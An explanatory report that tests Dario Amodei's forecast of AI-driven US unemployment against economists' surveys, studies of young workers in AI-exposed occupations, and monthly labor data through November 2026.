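Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work, and people moved to work the machines could not do. Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans", according to Fortune. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a summary by Ojha, says Amodei accepts that the economy has no fixed amount of work, but worries that AI differs from earlier technologies in its speed, its breadth and the way it moves from lower to higher levels of ability.

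Rapid AI progress leaves workers and employers less time to adjust. Because AI affects many occupations at once, people who lose their jobs also have more trouble finding similar work elsewhere. A junior analyst who loses a job in finance can't easily move into consulting or law if AI is taking over junior work there too. Retraining also helps less if AI overtakes less able workers first in every occupation, because they would still be less capable than AI after learning a new skill. This is why Amodei fears a lasting underclass.

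Amodei's evidence is better for what AI can do than for what employers will do with it. In an extract skybrian posted in *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, he cites the research organization METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about four hours. Amodei concedes that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. Thezvi, who worries more than Amodei about AI destroying humanity, gave powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

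### Whether people will get the new tasks

Most economists who disagree with Amodei start by citing history. The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of ‘White-Collar Bloodbath’?* quotes Paul Krugman on the "lump of labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that if a machine does some of the work, less remains for people. Krugman notes that American output per worker is more than four times what it was in 1952. The country could therefore produce as much as it did then with less than a quarter of the workers. The rest are not unemployed, because people spent their higher incomes on other things, which created other jobs.

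Much of that work was new. Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Jamie Dimon made the same case beside Amodei in May, saying capitalism is "very good at recreating jobs", though not always for a town that loses its factory, according to Fortune (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, accuses alarmists of repeating failed predictions made during earlier technological revolutions.

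Amodei's best reply is that AI may also be able to do the new tasks. New professions employed people after 1940 because machines couldn't do that work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute itself quotes Bill Beach, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as saying that AI "is also a new form of labor". Krugman's argument doesn't refute this reply, because there can be unlimited work and still little demand for people to do it.

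New professions also take time to appear. They grew from none to 60% of jobs in 78 years, which is about 0.8% of all jobs a year. Reaching 10% unemployment over five years would mean losing 9.3 million jobs, or about 1.2% of all jobs a year. Some of those people would move into existing professions, but history is better evidence that employment would eventually recover than that workers would avoid hardship during those five years.

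*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) considers two possibilities. In one, people fail to imagine the expertise that future work will require, and the problem is moving them from old work to new. In the other, machines make human expertise economically worthless, and democracies have to stay stable without a labor market that gives most adults a good income. David Autor is one of the best-known economists studying technology and jobs, so it matters that he takes the second possibility seriously.

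### How long adoption takes

Economists also expect businesses to take decades to make full use of AI. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects the timings forecasters have used. Goldman Sachs found that productivity booms typically began about 20 years after a breakthrough. At that point, roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology, twice the share of American firms using AI by late 2026. Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity.

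AI could spread faster than electric motors did because most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their plants to get the most from the motors. But companies still have to check AI's work, reorganize their staff and satisfy regulators. Amodei underestimated such delays in his forecast about AI-written code.

Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against Amodei's 2030 deadline, though the job losses could still happen later. Slow adoption would also make them easier to absorb, since demand would have longer to grow and fewer people would be looking for new work at once.

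### Bottlenecks and pay

The bottlenecks that Amdahl's law describes also protect workers, because the tasks AI can't do become more valuable. Some economists add, citing comparative advantage, that even if AI is better at everything, computing power is limited, so it makes economic sense to use AI where its lead is largest and leave other work to people.

*Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, an online essay, accepts both arguments but rejects the conclusion that ordinary people needn't worry. It points out that nearly everyone could have a job even as pay falls, entry-level routes into careers disappear and the owners of capital receive the gains. In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Cunningham summarizes, AI automates everything within 20 years and growth reaches 18% a year. Everyone still has work, but wages fall by about 85%.

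Bottlenecks and comparative advantage are thus good reasons to doubt a forecast of high unemployment, and much weaker reasons to expect good pay.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, doubts the growth as well. In 2024 he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Cunningham sets out the inputs. AI could help with 20% of American tasks, and using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, which is 4.6% of all tasks. On those tasks it would cut labor costs by 27%. Labor is only part of the cost of production, and Acemoglu's result implies a share of about 57%:

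0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7% over ten years

His exact figure was 0.71%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, where success depends on context, his estimate fell to less than 0.53%.

If these inputs are right, Amodei is wrong about jobs too. Saving 27% of the labor on 4.6% of tasks saves 1.2% of all labor. Even if employers turned the entire saving into job cuts, they would cut about 1.9 million jobs over a decade, based on employment in November 2021.

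The inputs are easy to dispute, though. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method in 2024 with their own reading of the evidence, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. If AI were involved in 30% of all work, as in the extreme scenario of the Anthropic model, and Acemoglu's other numbers stayed the same, productivity would rise by 4.6% in total and the labor saved would reach 8%. That would be a case of "so-so technologies", in which many jobs are lost without an economic boom.

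Acemoglu's method also leaves out the longer-term changes AI might bring, so researchers at the International Monetary Fund who used it for Europe looked only five years ahead. It gives a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2024 could do for existing businesses, but is a poor guide to the effects of AI that makes scientific discoveries.

### The survey by Karger and colleagues

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, part of the American central bank, is the most detailed comparison of the two camps. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Several of the researchers work at the Forecasting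 Research Institute, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the work.

Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey. They gave their overall forecasts for the economy, then new forecasts for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030, along with the probability of each scenario:

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
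| Research | Good literature reviews, but few solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements to existing technology | Years of research in months or days |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints | Can replace nearly all staff | No human can outperform AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Publishable novels, with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers slowly in some homes | As fast as most people in any American home | Faster than most people in any home in the world |

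The scenarios describe what AI can do, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. Respondents had to judge for themselves how much businesses would use AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table gives each group's median forecasts. Karger and colleagues combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts" in most of their results.

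| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the rapid scenario | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
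| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 59.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Every group expects growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030, which is close to the recent average but above the roughly 2% that most official and private forecasters expect. Economists gave slow adoption as the main reason for their caution, and also cited aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Even with rapid progress, they expect slower growth than the 4.1% a year the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973.

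The economists' median unemployment forecast for 2030 is 5%, or 6% with rapid progress. AI experts expect 8% in 2050 if progress is rapid. If the economists' combined forecasts followed a bell curve, their spread would imply roughly a 2% chance of unemployment being at least Amodei's 10% at the start of 2030, or 9% with rapid progress. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since unemployment can rise much further than it can fall.

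Economists expect a larger change in labor force participation. If AI progress is rapid, they expect the rate to fall from 62% in early 2026 to 55% in 2050. Even with slow progress it would fall to 59.2%, largely because the population is aging, so AI accounts for about 4.2 points of the seven-point drop. The paper describes AI's share as "roughly half" of the decline, though its own calculation gives about 60%, and puts the loss at around 10 million jobs.

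These departures could keep a lot of joblessness out of the unemployment rate. In the rapid scenario, 59.3% of adults would be in the labor force in 2030 and 6% of that group would be unemployed, so 55.7% of adults would have jobs. With slow progress, 61.5% of adults would be in the labor force. If the people who make up the difference had kept looking for work, unemployment in the rapid scenario would be about 9.4%. So economists who assume rapid progress expect almost as much joblessness as Amodei described, but with growth of 3.3%. Some of the people leaving the labor force might be doing so by choice, for example to retire early.

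Economists were also much less certain about the rapid scenario. Their combined forecasts give about a one in seven chance that participation will be below 45% in 2050 if progress is rapid, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

### What the experts disagree about

Economists differ more among themselves than the typical economist differs from the typical AI expert. The median economist gave slow progress about a 40% chance, and the median AI expert gave it about 30%. But a quarter of economists put the chance below 17%, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

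Karger and colleagues then asked whether experts disagree more about AI or about the economy. They measured how widely the economists' forecasts vary and split the variation into four parts:

| Share of the variation in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Unemployment, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy, for a given level of AI | 78.7% | 81.0% | 56.7% |
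| Disagreement about the economy, for a given level of AI | 16.1% | 15.3% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation in forecasts comes from people being unsure of their own predictions. Almost all the rest comes from disagreement about how a given level of AI capability would affect the economy, and very little comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become.

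The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote. Published forecasts partly support him. They range from 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), and are based on very different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh get 18% growth by assuming that AI does everything.

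The survey result also depends on whom the researchers asked. The typical economist expects about one percentage point more growth from rapid progress than from slower progress. Someone who raised the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 40% would therefore raise their growth forecast by only 0.3 points. Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress would matter far more among people who expected it to bring 30% growth.

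The method may also understate disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about the economy. The effect is probably small, since economists' growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points. Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently, although their written explanations suggest that most read the scenarios similarly.

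Cunningham's view can't explain the whole gap. In a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, the world economy grows by 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks. Economists surveyed about a scenario where AI is better than people at most tasks expect 3.3% American growth. Part of the difference is that Epoch's figure assumes AI is already doing the work, while the survey scenario describes only what AI can do. So the more important disagreement seems to be about how quickly businesses would use such AI and what would hold them back. The model also predicts 30% growth, which even its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect.

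### Builders against economists

The disagreement is sharper between the most outspoken AI developers and economists than between the two professions. AI experts in the survey expect the same economic growth up to 2030 as economists do. Even assuming rapid AI progress, they see only a 10% chance of growth reaching 6.5% or more by then, so most would find the upper part of Amodei's range at Davos implausible.

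*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from another panel, which includes people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of AI company leaders' warnings about superintelligence. The leaders also disagree with each other. Huang and Altman, for example, are optimistic about jobs.

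Economists are just as divided. Korinek built some of the most dramatic models of AI and growth before he joined Anthropic, while Acemoglu expects AI to have almost no effect. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, there is little dispute about the near future, and even Amodei's predictions imply a first phase of partial automation and fewer entry-level hires. The disagreement is about whether AI will then remain a tool that helps workers or go on to replace them.

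However, the survey is weak evidence about AI companies. The researchers sent roughly 2,200 invitations to people in the industry, and only 27 took part. Participating took eight hours, so those who agreed may not be typical. Only two of the economists were on the researchers' list of especially well-known names.

### The scenarios in December 2026

All the survey's forecasts predate the big advances of late 2026. In mathematics, AI has already gone well beyond the slow scenario, in which it rarely solves hard problems. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

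Software is between the slow and moderate scenarios. The best models now often finish day-long tasks, up from the four-hour tasks Amodei cited in January. The moderate scenario requires AI to handle almost all five-day jobs as reliably as a professional, which is a much higher standard than often succeeding. Robotics is advancing more slowly, as Amodei said at Davos. Respondents who departed from the scenarios as written most often expected this combination of fast progress in mental work and slow progress in robotics.

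With four years left, the slow scenario already looks too pessimistic about AI's ability to do mental work, although it could still be the best overall match if progress in robotics is disappointing this decade. Evidence from the past year supports the developers' view of AI's abilities. There is less evidence about the economic effects, which are the main source of disagreement among the experts.

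Economists may have become more open to the possibility of rapid progress. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey. The two surveys had different respondents, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The February economists' median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%, and their forecast for the rapid scenario was 3.0%, slightly lower than in the main survey.

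Concern has grown since then. In May, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quoted a New York Times report that most economists still saw little evidence of AI disrupting the job market but were beginning to take seriously the possibility that it soon could. In July, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that Korinek helped to organize. Korinek said, "We are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026).

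Some economists now expect faster growth than the survey's 2.5%. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline, which just reaches the bottom of the range Amodei gave at Davos.

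## What has happened to young workers and to the most exposed occupations

If AI is already displacing workers, the effect should appear first among beginners in the jobs AI can do best. An employer that needs fewer people often stops hiring before it lays anyone off, which hurts newcomers most. Beginners also rely heavily on codified knowledge, the kind taught in courses and manuals, which AI models can learn from text. Experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which comes from doing the job and is harder for AI to copy.

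In American payroll data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen well behind their employment in other occupations since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This is consistent with Amodei's warning, but unemployment among exposed workers has not risen unusually fast, and economists disagree about how much of the young workers' trouble AI has caused.

### How economists measure exposure

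Many studies rank occupations by their exposure to AI, using scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, first published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of its tasks' scores. The scores reflect what AI could do in early 2023, whether or not anyone was using it for those tasks.

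In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published an alternative called observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. If someone spends half the week on a task Claude automates, 30% on a task Claude helps with, and the rest on tasks that don't count, the job's observed exposure is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3), or 65%.

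Claude covered 75% of computer programmers' tasks, the highest share of any occupation, and 67% of data entry workers' tasks. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no tasks covered. In computer and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Legal limits, missing software and the need for people to check the work explain some of the gap. The rest may come from the data, which include only Claude usage.

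The Bureau of Labor Statistics also forecasts slightly slower job growth for occupations with higher observed exposure. For every ten points of exposure, projected growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower. Even for programmers, that comes to only 4.5 points.

### The "Canaries" study

The best-known test is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which updates work they first released in August 2025. They use payroll data from ADP, whose client firms employ more than 26 million American workers. From January 2021 to June 2026, they follow a fixed set of these firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

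Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now have about 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had grown at the same rate as the others. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

The headline figure has risen from 13% to 16% to 19%, but the 19% was calculated differently. The original 13%, and the 16% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in November 2025, compare workers within the same firm at the same time, so a company that shrinks its whole staff doesn't count as evidence about AI. The 19% has no such adjustment. The unadjusted figure for July 2025 was 15%, so the gap grew by four points in 11 months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the unadjusted figure, partly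 because it requires no modeling choices. They also found that the adjusted estimates were more sensitive to how they processed the data.

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so it isn't a count of lost jobs either. A graduate who becomes a physical therapy aide instead of a junior accountant lowers employment in the more exposed occupations and raises it in the less exposed ones, and both changes widen the gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%, which is still a poor result because employment grew in every older age group.

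Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the gap to employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022, and the decline was at least as large as in other jobs.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. The researchers used Anthropic's data on whether people use Claude to automate an occupation's tasks or to help them do those tasks (augmentation). In occupations with an automation score one standard deviation above average, employment of young workers grew about ten percentage points less than in average ones. A high augmentation score made no clear difference for young workers. The link with automation is steadily weaker for older workers. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern.

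The biggest complication is education, because exposed occupations employ far more college graduates, who may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 points. When the researchers adjust for each occupation's share of graduates, the gap shrinks to nine points and is only weakly significant. But nine may be too low, because if AI hurts graduates by being able to do what they learned in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

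ADP's clients also tend to be larger than typical employers, and more of their workers are in exposed jobs. By 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but only two in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two-point gap could easily be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in one and 21 in the other. Their results differ for education, health and public administration, partly because of revisions to the survey's population weights. The study is therefore more reliable for the office jobs Amodei talks about than for the whole economy.

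ADP supplied the data, helps fund the Stanford lab where the authors work, and could review the paper to protect confidential information. ADP has no obvious interest in a particular result.

### What other American data show

Government payroll records, which cover far more employers, show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within states instead of occupations. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12% in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The main cause was again less hiring.

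AI alone does not easily explain the timing. Tucker finds that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared, when it could do very little of anyone's job. Some employers may have paused hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but few could have replaced a junior employee with it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that part of the early decline probably had other causes. When they compare workers within the same firm, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024, which is a more plausible date for an effect of AI.

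Atkinson and Yamco (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reach a similar result in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. They find some link between AI exposure and falling employment, but only among younger workers, and infer that AI has had only a slight effect on the national unemployment rate.

### Denmark, where the decline does not follow AI use

None of these studies can show whether the employers that cut back on young workers are the ones using AI. ADP removes firms' names, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and by less in those that use it least. But states that use Claude heavily probably differ in other ways, including how much they depend on the technology industry.

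Denmark has better records, and *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses them to study workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of each person's job, hours and earnings. It then compares people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

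Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, even where employers had also bought their own chatbot and trained people to use it. Adoption had no measurable effect on earnings or hours either, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%.

Workers did use the tools. At workplaces that did all three things, 93% of workers had used chatbots for work, 28% used them daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Among all users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Some took on new work, such as checking what AI had written.

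This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but it has two important limits. First, the records end in December 2024, before coding agents such as Claude Code came out, and cover only about the first year of the US decline that remains in within-firm comparisons. Second, the comparison group also used AI, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. If AI made employers everywhere more cautious about hiring beginners, adopters and non-adopters would both cut back, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

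### Unemployment and the mix of occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. The gap between the two groups' rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

Their test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would miss a small effect, but it would detect a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, which would double the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%. They also calculate that laying off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce would raise national unemployment from 4% to 13%. By the same arithmetic, laying off about two thirds of these workers would raise it to Amodei's 10%.

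Hiring looked weaker among workers aged 22 to 25, who became about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, compared with the trend in unexposed ones. That result is only just statistically significant, and older workers showed no such fall. Anthropic corrected the chart of these figures on 8 March because its labels were reversed, according to TechInformed.

Researchers outside Anthropic also found that unemployment had not risen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, calculated that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. That looks like a generally weaker labor market.

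Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab study whether the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, is changing unusually fast. If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, the share in exposed jobs should shrink. In a Brookings article on the October 2025 edition of their analysis, they described 33 months of broad stability. Early in 2026 they still called anxiety about AI's effect on the labor market "largely speculative", Charter reported. Their findings had changed little by June 2026. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes a modest effect on employment, similar to that of computers and the internet when they arrived.

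The occupational mix is a poor measure of job losses among early-career workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up about 9% of the labor force, according to Courier Texas, and in the ADP data about 57% of that age group worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Young workers in those occupations are therefore roughly 5% of all workers, and an 11% drop in their employment would change the national mix by about half a percentage point, which could easily be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes. The mix also stays the same if a law firm replaces a junior lawyer with a senior one.

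### Why pay has held up

J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Dallas Fed, argues in a February 2026 study that if AI were simply replacing people, both employment and pay in exposed jobs should fall (Fortune, 2026). Employment in highly exposed industries has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen, according to the summary by Karger and colleagues.

Davis explains this with the experience premium, which is how much more an experienced worker earns than a beginner in the same occupation. A large premium suggests that the job depends on tacit knowledge. The Dallas Fed reports that in occupations with a very large premium, wages grew about 0.2 percentage points faster where AI exposure was higher. In occupations with a very small premium, higher exposure was associated with slower wage growth. This fits the idea that AI replaces beginners and helps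 experienced workers.

Average wages can mislead, though, because they can rise without anyone getting a raise. If a firm employs one analyst at $60,000 and another at $100,000, average pay is $80,000. If the junior analyst leaves and isn't replaced, the average rises to $100,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by looking separately at new hires and people who stayed in their jobs. They found only small differences in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a great deal in technology and finance.

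### McCrory's essay of July 2026

In his July essay on X, McCrory used newer government data and again found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. But he also reported that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had softened over the past year, according to Lichtenberg.

McCrory thinks this is because AI's abilities are still very uneven. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the Department of Labor's list, so every job still needs a person. Claude also works better for people who know their field, and people get better results after six months of using it. McCrory argues that neither would be true if AI were good enough on its own. The six-month finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who get poor results may stop using Claude before then.

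Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the essay, reports that output per hour grew by 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, up from 1.6% before the pandemic. The 2.0% rate is about a third of the lowest rate that Amodei's combination would require.

Lichtenberg thinks these findings undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original forecast. They are weaker evidence against it than Lichtenberg suggests, because Amodei did not claim that displacement had begun, and his forecast runs until May 2030. McCrory's forecast of no noticeable rise covers only the year to July 2027. Writing with Korinek and colleagues in September, McCrory accepted that the weak effects so far could be the start of an extreme change.

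Amodei calls AI a general substitute for human labor, while McCrory describes it as a tool that makes skilled people more productive. McCrory's description fits the data up to mid-2026 better. But he also says that future models may replace more work, so they disagree partly about how soon that will happen.

### How hiring can fall without raising unemployment

Suppose a company has 100 junior analysts. Each year 30 leave or win promotion, and it normally hires 30 more. If it hires only 20, it has 90 analysts at the end of the year, and nobody has lost a job. Whether anyone becomes unemployed depends on what the ten people it didn't hire do next:

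| What the person does instead | Young people in exposed jobs | National unemployment rate | Unemployment rate of exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a café | Fewer | No change | No change |
| Leaves the labor force to study full time | Fewer | Almost no change | No change |
| Looks for a first job | Fewer | Higher | No change |
| Looks for work after leaving an exposed job | Fewer | Higher | Higher |

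The household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation, so they cannot raise the unemployment rate for exposed occupations.

Payroll records show all four cases, but Massenkoff and McCrory's main test shows only the last, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can find a large gap where Anthropic finds no rise in unemployment. A wave of layoffs among experienced office workers would be much harder to miss, because those workers would be counted as unemployed accountants, programmers or managers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one possible early sign of such layoffs from a study by Hyman and colleagues, which tentatively suggests higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers in California.

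### Interest rates, the pandemic boom and taxes

Higher interest rates are unlikely to explain most of the 18-point gap. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for this sensitivity. Their measure predates 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Tucker, using a different method, attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. The gap also continued to widen after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

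The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains more. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and had happened by November 2022. The other 17 came later and took young people's relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 levels.

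Technology companies similarly expanded sharply in the early 2020s and then shrank a little. But only about one in ten young graduates works in the industry, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. Excluding technology firms narrows the gap only slightly, and excluding computer occupations barely changes it.

That also counts against the tax explanation. From 2022, American companies had to deduct the cost of developing software over several years instead of all at once. A start-up that took in $10 million and spent it all on programmers could owe tax despite making no profit. The change probably discouraged some software hiring, but it cannot easily explain fewer junior jobs in customer service or accounting. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, and the gap has grown since then.

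Weak hiring in general is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened, but the Youth Unemployment Crisis Is Already* (2026) points to a slowdown in seasonal jobs for teenagers, work that AI barely affects. A general freeze could hit exposed occupations harder because more of their workers start after college and depend on employers hiring when they graduate. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

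Remote work is another possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring, since beginners may be harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result with payroll data.

AI therefore probably explains some of the gap, and more of its growth since 2024 than of its earlier growth. The continued widening and the link with automation are hard to explain otherwise. But the Danish results and the effect of adjusting for education are good reasons not to attribute all 19% to AI.

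If the ADP pattern held across the country and everyone missing from these jobs were looking for work, the national unemployment rate would be about 1.1 points higher. If every worker aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of occupations became unemployed, the rate would rise from 4.2%, its June 2026 level, to a little over 9%. Reaching 10% would require job losses among older workers too, and in June 2026 the number of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed jobs was still well above its 2022 level.

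## US unemployment in 2026 compared with the 10% figure

US unemployment fell from 4.4% in December 2025, the latest figure available when Amodei spoke at Davos, to 4.0% in November 2026. Another 10 million people would have had to be out of work that November for the rate to reach 10%. The rate fell because the labor force shrank while the number of people with jobs hardly changed.

The figures below come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The job numbers come from a survey of employers, and the other two columns come from a survey of households.

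| Month | Unemployment rate | Participation rate | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4.4% | 62.4% | −17,000 |
| January 2026 | 4.3% | 62.1% | +160,000 |
| February | 4.4% | 62.0% | −156,000 |
| March | 4.3% | 61.9% | +214,000 |
| April | 4.3% | 61.8% | +148,000 |
| May | 4.3% | 61.8% | +63,000 |
| June | 4.2% | 61.5% | +31,000 |
| July | 4.1% | 61.4% | −10,000 |
| August | 4.1% | 61.6% | +186,000 |
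| September | 4.2% | 61.8% | +3,000 |
| October | 4.1% | 61.9% | +144,000 |
| November | 4.0% | 61.8% | −6,000 |

Small revisions are normal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put unemployment for November 2025 at 4.6% and now puts it at 4.5%.

### What it would take to reach 10%

In November 2026 the labor force was 170.5 million people, of whom 6.9 million were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). At 10%, about 17.1 million would be unemployed, 10.2 million more. If the labor force stays the same size, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by an average of about 242,000 a month for 42 months to reach 10% by the end of May 2030, the fairest deadline for Amodei's 2025 forecast. Over the past year the number fell by about 76,000 a month.

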